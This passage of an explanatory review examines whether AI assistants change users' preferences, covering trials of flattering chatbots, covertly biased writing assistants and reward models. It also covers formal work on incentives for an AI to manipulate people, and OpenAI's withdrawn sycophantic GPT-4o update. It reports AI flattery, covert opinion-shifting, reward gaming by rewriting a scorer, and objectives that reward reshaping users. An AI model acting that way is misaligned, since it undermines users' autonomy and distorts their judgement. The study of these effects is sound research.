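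People who used the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering AI changed the standard against which people judged others. With the neutral AI, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering AI, that gap shrank to 0.13 points, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

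This is good evidence that an AI's manner can affect how people feel about their human relationships, but weaker evidence that the effect builds up, because the change in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted. The group without an AI did not take the weekly surveys, which asked about satisfaction, so the satisfaction result could partly mean that the neutral AI made people more satisfied with others. The effects on advice-seeking were no larger for people with weak social ties or high initial trust in AI advice, so they don't seem limited to especially vulnerable people.

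The two long trials also had conflicting results on whether people feel more understood over time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood over three weeks by both the neutral and the flattering AI, even though neither AI remembered earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feeling understood declined with every version of the chatbot. This may be because the trials used different models, or because half of the British participants were debating policy, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to seem understanding. It is too early to say that people always tire of an assistant's warmth.

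In a final experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of AI and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose an assistant's style won't protect them from flattery. But each conversation was only three turns long, so the choices were again based on first impressions, and some people who chose the flattering AI might have changed their minds after a month.

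### Writing with an assistant that favours one side

People's wants also include their views on how society should be run, and an assistant can influence those views without discussing them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was secretly biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with its bias, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

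According to Scientific American, researchers more recently studied several contentious issues, including the death penalty, and people's attitudes again moved towards the suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the influence found in that research, published in *Science Advances*, as covert. Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested text.

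Some writers changed their views even though they rejected every suggestion, so feeling committed to a sentence they had chosen can't be the only cause. For them, reading the suggestions must have been enough. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found a likely reason when they replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for a second or two, often before she had worked out her next thought. She then stopped looking for her own ideas and considered whether she agreed with the one on the screen.

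Most writers accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with, even ones they would never have thought of. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up including fake news and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". The writer could endorse each point, but together the points made a different argument from the one planned.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier social media experiment. Writers who saw suggestions about a topic wrote more about it, even after allowing for text they had accepted directly. Some of this may be because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed.

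The writers in the interviews felt in control because they could always change the text later, but that may not be enough to give them control. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without an AI's help, and 11,091 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which had AI help. The AI's help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions, even though the writers had edited and approved the text. Even an approved paragraph may therefore be poor evidence of what its writer thought before using the assistant.

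Talking with an assistant can change people's opinions even when it isn't meant to argue for a side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue aloud with an AI. Compared with a group that had no conversation, their opinions moved down by 0.96 points when the AI argued in one direction, up by 0.38 when it argued in the other, and down by 0.37 when it was supposed to be non-directive. The non-directive AI may have had a slight, unintended leaning, or people may have changed their minds by thinking the issue through, which is a change they might welcome.

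Most of the effect of a single conversation seems to wear off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after an AI or a human persuader had tried to change their attitudes. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. But someone who writes with the same assistant every day sees new suggestions before the influence of the old ones has had months to fade.

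## Are the measured changes really changes of preference?

Researchers have rarely measured directly whether using an assistant changes how people rank the same options. They have mostly recorded ratings, intentions and feelings, and a sceptic can explain shifts in these without supposing that anyone's preferences have changed:

- People may answer the same question differently on different days, for no lasting reason.
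- A chatbot may be exciting because it is new, and the excitement wears off.
- Users may learn what a chatbot can do. A man who asks for help with a difficult email and receives some kind words discovers that it can comfort him, and he may return for more without wanting comfort any more than before.
- Heavy users may have differed from light users before they started.
- Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

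Random assignment removes some of these problems. If researchers randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral AI, the two groups start out alike on average, and statisticians can calculate how much they are likely to differ by chance. Noise and earlier differences are therefore unlikely to explain the differences between groups in the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, unless different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Noise and earlier differences are a bigger problem for claims about individuals, such as the claim that 23% of participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

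Randomization does not remove the effects of novelty, learning or participants' guesses about the study's purpose. One version of a chatbot may be more novel than another, teach its users more, or make that purpose more obvious.

### How much answers vary without an assistant

To judge whether an assistant has changed someone's answers, a researcher needs to know how much those answers would have varied anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this for moral judgements. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, based on eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. The results cover the 404 people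 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. No assistant advised them, so the results give a baseline for how much such judgements ordinarily vary.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order each time. Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their most common answer. For example, someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

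This much variation can easily mislead a researcher who asks each question once before and once after a period of use. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the researcher will record a change 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if the assistant had no effect on her.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was not just random, because people were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, weighed more facts or took longer to decide. But fixed preferences would also produce less consistent answers to difficult pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, an option whose score is always 1.4 points higher than the other's is chosen only 80% of the time.

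The team also examined whether people's way of deciding had changed. For each participant and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicted choices from the eight facts. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability is 1 if the two models agree completely and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, it is 0.6. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models can disagree even when the person has not changed. This error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, but agreement fell slightly as that time increased (a correlation of −0.12). Some people's decisions therefore seem to have drifted, even over a few days.

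Participants whose answers were consistent tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Someone might begin by weighing the patients' children, drinking and time on the waiting list, and end by choosing whichever patient would gain more years of life. She may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired and want to finish, and her choices alone don't show which. An assistant that is supposed to reflect her values should follow the change in the first case but ignore it in the second.

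153 people had both less stable answers and less stable models than most participants. They kept using many facts, but the importance they gave to each one varied a good deal, which looks more like chance. They also answered faster than people who had inconsistent answers but stable models. The researchers' measure of movement adds up changes across sessions, so it can only increase, and its rise is not in itself evidence of a lasting change.

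The instability made people harder to predict. AI models trained on one person's choices had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices, though that model made more mistakes in every group.

For the least stable group, prediction errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Constant noise would have made predictions equally bad at every date, so either these people's preferences were drifting or they were becoming more careless. The judgements were hypothetical and covered only two weeks, so the baseline for real choices over a year could be quite different.

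### Why heavy users are a poor comparison group

A researcher could try to measure the effect of use by comparing people who use a chatbot a lot with people who use it little. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, as part of a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

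Participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but one participant averaged almost 28. Those who spent more time were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The team measured dependence by asking about distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

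Use could have caused this dependence, but the dependence could equally have caused the use, or something else could have increased both. Suppose a man's relationship ends in the second week. He is lonelier and has more free evenings, so he talks to the chatbot for longer and feels he needs it more. He might have become just as lonely without the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how dependent people were at the start, which strongly predicted how dependent they were at the end. This accounts for differences that already existed, but not for events during the trial, such as a break-up. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the starting level includes any effect of that week. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the month could have come from holidays or the season.

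The effects of the randomized conditions are also uncertain. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were less dependent than text users after the team adjusted for time spent. But the voices affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who spoke to the expressive voice for six minutes was typical of that group. Comparing people who spent equal time matches keen text users with ordinary voice users, which alone can make text look worse.

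Another version of the abstract, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This is the trial's clearest result, but the researchers did not randomize how much people used the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that reducing heavy users' use would make them less dependent. Heavy use may still help a company notice people who need support.

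Surveys that question people only once are even weaker evidence of change. According to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, such a survey does not measure change, even if its respondents have used a platform for years. People who became bored or unhappy with a companion chatbot may have stopped using it long before the survey.

### Taking the assistant away

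Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI by taking it away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI addresses and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from another device.

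Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support, but their mood did not detectably improve.

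Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This does not establish that the effect had grown, because only 442 people answered that survey. The team had also planned for effects of at least 0.3, and the first result (p = 0.028) is compatible with anything from about 0.01 to 0.19. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, whose members stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. In that group, 74% completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% in the fourteen-day group. Correcting for dropout gave similar estimates for the end of the two weeks.

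Taking an assistant away from people who already use it can show how that use affects them now. Novelty is a less likely explanation here than in a trial of a new chatbot, since every participant had used ChatGPT for at least a month. Loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, while time spent on it each day made no difference. This fits the idea that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. But people who opened an account early may differ from those who came later, and the researchers couldn't assign how long each person had held one.

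The results do not show that using AI had changed what people wanted. Loneliness and time with others can change while preferences stay the same. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. A woman who always prefers the quickest source of a recipe will call her mother when the AI is blocked, because her options have changed. She may enjoy the call without coming to prefer it to asking the AI.

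People's use of AI once they had it again is more relevant to their preferences. The fourteen-day group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Perhaps participants who had just been paid to give up AI felt they ought to report using it less. The researchers had chosen a one-day control group partly to reduce this bias, but people still knew how long they had gone without AI. The records cover only ChatGPT and a smaller group of people, so they can't rule out a modest fall in use.

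The sample excludes people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who had grown very attached to an assistant might have refused, and a change of preference might be easiest to find in such people.

### Attachment and addiction need stronger evidence

In a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-workers examined whether the evidence supports describing users' bonds with chatbots as attachment or addiction, as researchers sometimes do. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies fall short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

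In psychology, attachment has four parts. A person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, draws on the relationship for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. A user who is sad to lose a chatbot shows only the last of these. Addiction requires losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. Using a chatbot for reassurance every night is not enough by itself to count as addiction.

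Looser definitions can make dependence seem very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users that measured dependence with the researchers' own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76%. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes, and some researchers have adapted criteria for gaming or social media addiction.

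The review by Impram and colleagues is a good reason to avoid clinical language, but a weaker challenge to the view that use changes preferences. A man can come to prefer a chatbot to his brother for advice about work without being attached or addicted to it. Failing to show attachment also doesn't establish that there is none, especially with so few studies. The reviewers did not aim to cover everything, and they had lost the detailed records of their original search.

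### A trial that could separate the explanations

A better trial would measure preferences through choices with real consequences. Participants could bring a problem from their own lives and rank three ways to spend half an hour on it: with an assistant, with a trained human adviser, or with a friend. The researchers would then randomly select some of these rankings and arrange the highest-ranked available option. Comparing all the options at once would reduce the influence of habit. The researchers could also ask each person for the smallest payment they would accept to give up the assistant for a week.

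The researchers would recruit people who had rarely asked an AI for personal advice. Before the trial, everyone would make these choices twice, two weeks apart, to show how much their answers vary without treatment. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups for six months. Two groups would use the same unchanging assistant, one for five minutes a day and the other for thirty. A third would read other people's conversations with it and reports of how good its advice had proved to be. The fourth would neither use the assistant nor read this material.

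Each month, all four groups would choose again between the same options, described in the same way. To check whether participants were choosing what they thought the researchers expected, the researchers could tell half of each group that they expected people to grow keener on AI and the other half that they expected the opposite, and explain the deception afterwards. At the end, the two groups of users would go without the assistant for a month and then choose again.

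| Explanation | What the trial would find if it were correct |
|---|---|
| Noise | Choices change about as much as they did between the two tests before the trial, and the groups do not differ |
| Novelty | Users favour the assistant at first, but the difference fades with use and returns after the month without it |
| New information | Readers' choices change as much as users' choices |
| Earlier differences | People who choose to spend extra time favour the assistant, but those assigned thirty minutes do so no more than those assigned five |
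| Guessing | Choices follow what the researchers said they expected |
| Preference change | Users' choices move further than readers' choices, and much of the difference remains after the month without the assistant |

Several explanations could be partly correct, so the researchers would need to estimate the size of each effect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.10 standard deviations, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier choices would reduce that number, but the trial would still be larger than any described here.

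New information would remain the hardest explanation to exclude, because people learn things by using an assistant that they can't learn by reading about it. A woman who has never talked to a chatbot about her divorce doesn't know what that would be like. If she tries it and likes it, she may have discovered a preference she already had. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving every participant a few conversations before the first test and measuring only the changes that came after.

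## Why a fixed reward model cannot represent changing preferences

If a trial of that kind found that people's preferences really do change as they use an assistant, a standard reward model could not represent the change. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines such a model as a function of the prompt and the response alone.

*Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail. It can go stale, or the AI trained on it can exploit it. The paper's example of exploitation is a coding task in which the AI can rewrite the program that scores its work. Changing preferences could cause either failure. A reward model fitted to last year's choices goes stale if people's preferences have since changed independently of the assistant. If the assistant can influence those preferences, it may get higher scores by changing what people want without serving them any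 better.

### One score for every stage of use

Imagine that a user writes that she didn't get a job, and the assistant could send either a warm reply or a plain one. Among new users, 70% prefer the warm reply. Among experienced users, only 40% do. (This is a bigger change than Kirk and colleagues found, since the lead of their warmer chatbots fell from 11 points to 4 but did not reverse.)

Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in scores that would reproduce any share of choices:

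r(warm) − r(plain) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of people who prefer the warm reply.

| Source of the comparisons | Share preferring the warm reply | Score gap that fits |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 70% | 0.85 |
| Experienced users | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled gap of 0.20 understates how much new users prefer the warm reply and has the wrong sign for experienced users. More data wouldn't help, because a million comparisons from the same mix of people would still give 0.20.

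Training can then turn a small error in the score into a large one in behaviour. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) includes the standard formula for what an ideally trained model would do:

share after training ∝ share before training × e^(score / λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If the two replies were equally common before training and λ is 0.1, an assistant trained on the pooled scores sends the warm reply 88% of the time, to new and experienced users alike. An assistant trained on scores fitted only to experienced users would send them the warm reply about 2% of the time.

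The pooled model's average loss is 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both replies the same score. An engineer could easily miss the problem and conclude that people have no strong views about warmth, or that they answer carelessly. But a model given each person's group would have a loss of 0.642.

The pooled score can also change even if nobody's preferences do. In this example, the plain reply scores higher once experienced users supply more than two thirds of the comparisons. A company whose scores drift over the years may therefore be seeing a change in who supplies the comparisons.

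Most developers who use human feedback train a single reward model on pooled comparisons, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model, but Keswani and colleagues explain that it produces the same compromise between differing preferences because it trains the assistant directly on the same pooled comparisons.

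A developer could separate new users from experienced ones by adding each user's history to the reward model's input. But the developer still couldn't tell from the scores whether experienced users' preferences had changed on their own or because of the assistant.

### A model in which the person can change

To study that possibility, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the usual mathematical model of an AI that makes a series of decisions. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the AI observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. The rule that assigns rewards always stays the same. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

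- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as what the conversation has covered or whether the user has booked a flight.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take, such as the replies it could send.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ after action a.
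- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

T includes the assistant's influence on the person, because a single action can change both the world and the person. For example, an assistant that books a woman's flight may also make her keener on flying.

The family of reward functions can represent people's judgments about moments when they would be in a different frame of mind. For example, a man who is sober on Monday can have firm views about what a barman should serve him on Friday night, even if he knows he will disagree with them on Friday.

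A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in another state. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. The AI's designer must then decide which state's reward function counts at each step, and the reward functions alone don't determine that choice.

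Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring whole histories can be turned into a standard Markov decision process with the same optimal policies, by storing the full history in the state and giving the reward at the end. A fixed reward function can therefore represent changing preferences if it takes enough information as input, but the designer still has to choose how it weighs a person's earlier judgements against her later ones.

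Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what the AI does with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes the probabilities of the person's future cognitive states, compared with doing nothing. If even one optimal policy leaves those probabilities unchanged, the objective creates no influence incentive.

The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, and good influence as well as bad. For example, a language tutor that gets its pupils to enjoy French influences them.

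### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural outlook. The outside world never changes, so the example needs only the scores that Bob gives in each frame of mind:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
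|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural outlook | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

With his natural outlook, Bob wants the AI to never show him this material, even if he later comes to like it. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI to always show it to him. No policy is optimal by both standards, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

One natural way to resolve the ambiguity is to let Bob judge each moment as he experiences it. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total real-time reward:

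U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Bob's cognitive state at step t is θt. He starts with his natural outlook, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100 points. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, and each further theory scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

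An AI that maximizes this sum over three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. By his original standards, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000, but the sum applies those standards only once.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on facts that aren't in the scores or transitions. Carroll and colleagues give the same structure and scores to a second example, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her in future, including when she is tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be happy for the AI to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the scores and transitions can treat the two cases differently.

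### Holding people to their first preferences

A designer could try to remove the temptation to change Bob by using his initial preferences to score every step:

U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This is initial reward, which is close to what a developer would get by fitting a reward model once and using it to train an assistant over long conversations. It works well if Bob starts with his natural outlook, because the AI then never shows him a conspiracy theory.

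But if the developer collects Bob's preferences during a month when he is a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to always show him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the AI would draw him back in, whatever he now wanted, an effect called lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary example, in which a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, which makes it harder for him to question them, as he would otherwise have done.

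Lock-in can also work by keeping people away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues analyse a cooking game in which a player and a robot make soup together. At first the player enjoys only serving the soup, but each onion she puts in a pot makes her enjoy handling onions more. If the robot is scored by her initial tastes, it has an incentive to stop her from ever handling an onion, even when her handling onions would help the team. If it is scored by her enjoyment at each moment, it would instead block the plates until she took up onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy.

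Optimizing for a person's initial reward doesn't always keep their preferences from changing, however. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, which his later self would score at −10 per step. The AI changes his feelings even though the designer left his future feelings out of its objective.

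An out-of-date reward model causes lock-in only if the assistant affects how users' preferences develop. If a developer trains an assistant on single replies, using comparisons from new users, experienced users may find it too gushing. That is a nuisance, but it doesn't stop their preferences from changing.

### When influence must eventually pay

Bob's case is not a quirk of the numbers in the table. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a whole class of cases, under these assumptions:

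- The model has finitely many states and actions, and nothing in it happens by chance.
- The person has two cognitive states, θ₁ at the start and θ₂.
- She can move to θ₂ only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a state that it is able to reach.
- She can never go back to θ₁.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, if the AI follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. The theorem applies if some policy π satisfies

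r̄(π, s′, θ₂) − max r̄(π₁, s₀, θ₁) > ε

for some ε above zero. Here s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influencing action, and the maximum is over all policies π₁ that never influence the person. If the condition holds and the AI plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will influence her.

If the AI could get more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then over a long enough time it gets more total reward by changing her. The proof is that influencing her may reduce the AI's reward at first, but this loss is limited. Afterwards the AI gains more than ε per step on average, which eventually makes up for the loss.

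Bob doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing. If the change were permanent, the theorem would apply. The first conspiracy theory would give the AI 110 points less than doing nothing (−100 instead of +10), and each later one would give it 90 more, so the AI would be ahead after two more steps.

"Far enough ahead" may mean a very long time. If the gain were only 0.1 points per step, the AI would need more than 1,100 steps to recover the same 110 points. It also matters a great deal whether the influence lasts. Most of the effect of one persuasive conversation seems to fade within months, and an assistant whose influence wears off has to keep giving up points to renew it. The theorem also applies to a tutor that gets a child to love reading, so it shows when influence increases total reward, not when it harms anyone.

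### Planning less far ahead

If influence increases the AI's total reward only in the long run, a designer might make the AI plan just one or two steps ahead. This would protect Bob, since changing him does so only from the third step. It would also rule out any influence that takes more steps than the AI plans for.

Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately but do damage later. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. Suppose a reader who trusts a website gives clickbait 3 points and real news 2 (the numbers are invented). She stops trusting the site after one clickbait story, and from then on she gives news 1 point and clickbait none.

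A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, which earns 3 points on the first visit, over news, which earns 2. Over ten visits it earns 12 points, while a system that always sent news would earn 20. A system that plans two steps ahead sends news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 points and clickbait followed by news earns 4. If it makes a new plan at every visit, it never sends the clickbait, because each plan leaves it for the next visit.

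The reader's trust is the cognitive state that changes here. She may want the same things from a website as before, but she no longer believes its headlines. The DR-MDP has the same form whether an AI changes someone's beliefs or her preferences.

Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some incentives and creates others, and it can do both to the same kind of influence. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

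Companies face this choice. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people later regret. But if an assistant can make people easier to satisfy, training it for long-term satisfaction also rewards it for doing so.

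How far ahead a system plans isn't always obvious, either. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. It chose only the next video each time, but the prediction also depended on what the user would watch after that. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system will approach the best long-term plan if the company repeatedly runs it, records the results and refits the predictions, provided that the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour is stable enough. The same could happen with an assistant if its developer scored each reply by whether the user came back the following month.

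### The precedent of recommender systems

Researchers studied these incentives in recommender systems before they studied them in chatbots. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks. The user clicks according to what she wants at that moment, so the total reward is close to real-time reward.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how people's choice of content and its influence on them can reinforce each other. People choose content that suits their existing interests, the content changes those interests, and the new interests guide the next choice. Repeated choices are therefore weak evidence of a preference independent of the content, and a user's next prompt to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Other experiences can weaken this process, so it doesn't always escalate.

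An earlier paper by Carroll and others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), tried to predict such changes before a recommender goes into use. The researchers trained a model of how users' preferences develop, defined which shifts counted as safe, and penalized the recommender for causing others. In simulations, the shifts caused by the penalized recommenders were significantly closer to the safe ones.

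The approach at least lets engineers estimate and limit influence. But the researchers had not applied it to real users, and because nobody can observe preferences directly, they could check only whether the model predicted behaviour. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning had learned harmful long-term strategies.

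### How much depends on the numbers

The examples show that an objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. Carroll and colleagues chose scores that a person in each state might plausibly report. A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Bob gets so much out of conspiracy theories, he is better off with them. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes one can add up a person's scores over time and compare scores he gives in different frames of mind. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

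Another of their examples shows how much depends on comparing scores across states. In her usual state, a person gives 5 points if the AI does nothing and 0 if it influences her. In her altered state, she gives 25 and 20. In both states, she prefers the AI to do nothing by five points. But over ten steps, real-time reward is 50 if the AI never influences her and 185 if it influences her nine times and then stops, because all her scores are higher in the altered state.

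A reward model fitted to choices between two answers couldn't detect that difference. Only gaps between scores affect the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the person's choices would look the same in both states. Likewise, subtracting 150 from both of Bob's scores as a conspiracy theorist would leave his choices unchanged, but conspiracy theories would then score −50 at each later step, and the AI would get the most reward by never showing him any. Whether changing Bob increases the AI's reward therefore depends on the level of his scores in each state, which comparisons between answers don't measure.

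This weakens the argument as a prediction about assistants trained on comparisons. The argument applies more directly to feedback on a single response, such as a click or a thumbs-up. Even then, a thumbs-up from an excited user may not mean the same thing as one from a calm user.

The baseline of doing nothing is also hard to define for an assistant, because silence and refusal may themselves affect a user who asks a question. Carroll and colleagues accept this difficulty and argue that designers should be more careful about influence where the baseline is unclear.

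A further weakness is that the cognitive state combines preferences with beliefs. If Bob has changed only because the AI told him things that aren't true, accurate information might change him back. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a model that tracks the two separately. It also separates the AI's actions from its designers' choices about the interaction, such as how the screen presents options. These distinctions make it clearer what has changed and who is responsible. But an AI would have to infer both preferences and beliefs from behaviour, and researchers have struggled to tell them apart even in controlled trials.

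### How closely ordinary training matches

Standard training from human feedback doesn't fit Bob's story well, because it rewards the assistant for single responses. Carroll and colleagues compare this to planning one step ahead, counting each reply as one step. Such training gives the assistant no reason to spend a week changing a user so that the user will approve of it the next week.

A fixed reward model can still reward influence within a single reply, because it favours whatever wins immediate approval, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue. But that approval usually comes from a paid contractor, so any effect on users' preferences is a by-product.

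Carroll and colleagues present their comparisons with real training methods as informal. The comparisons assume that the AI has enough information to work out a person's cognitive state, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers the situations users will meet. If the AI can't tell people or their states apart, the reward model mixes many people's judgements from different times, as the pooled score of 0.20 did, and may not match what anyone wants.

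Training on users' own feedback over whole conversations would match real-time reward more closely. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a step toward it in a ChatGPT update, later withdrawn, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it.

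The episode is good evidence that users' immediate approval can push an assistant towards flattery, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT changed what its users wanted, or that it had learned to give up approval now for more later. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, and called its explanation an early assessment.

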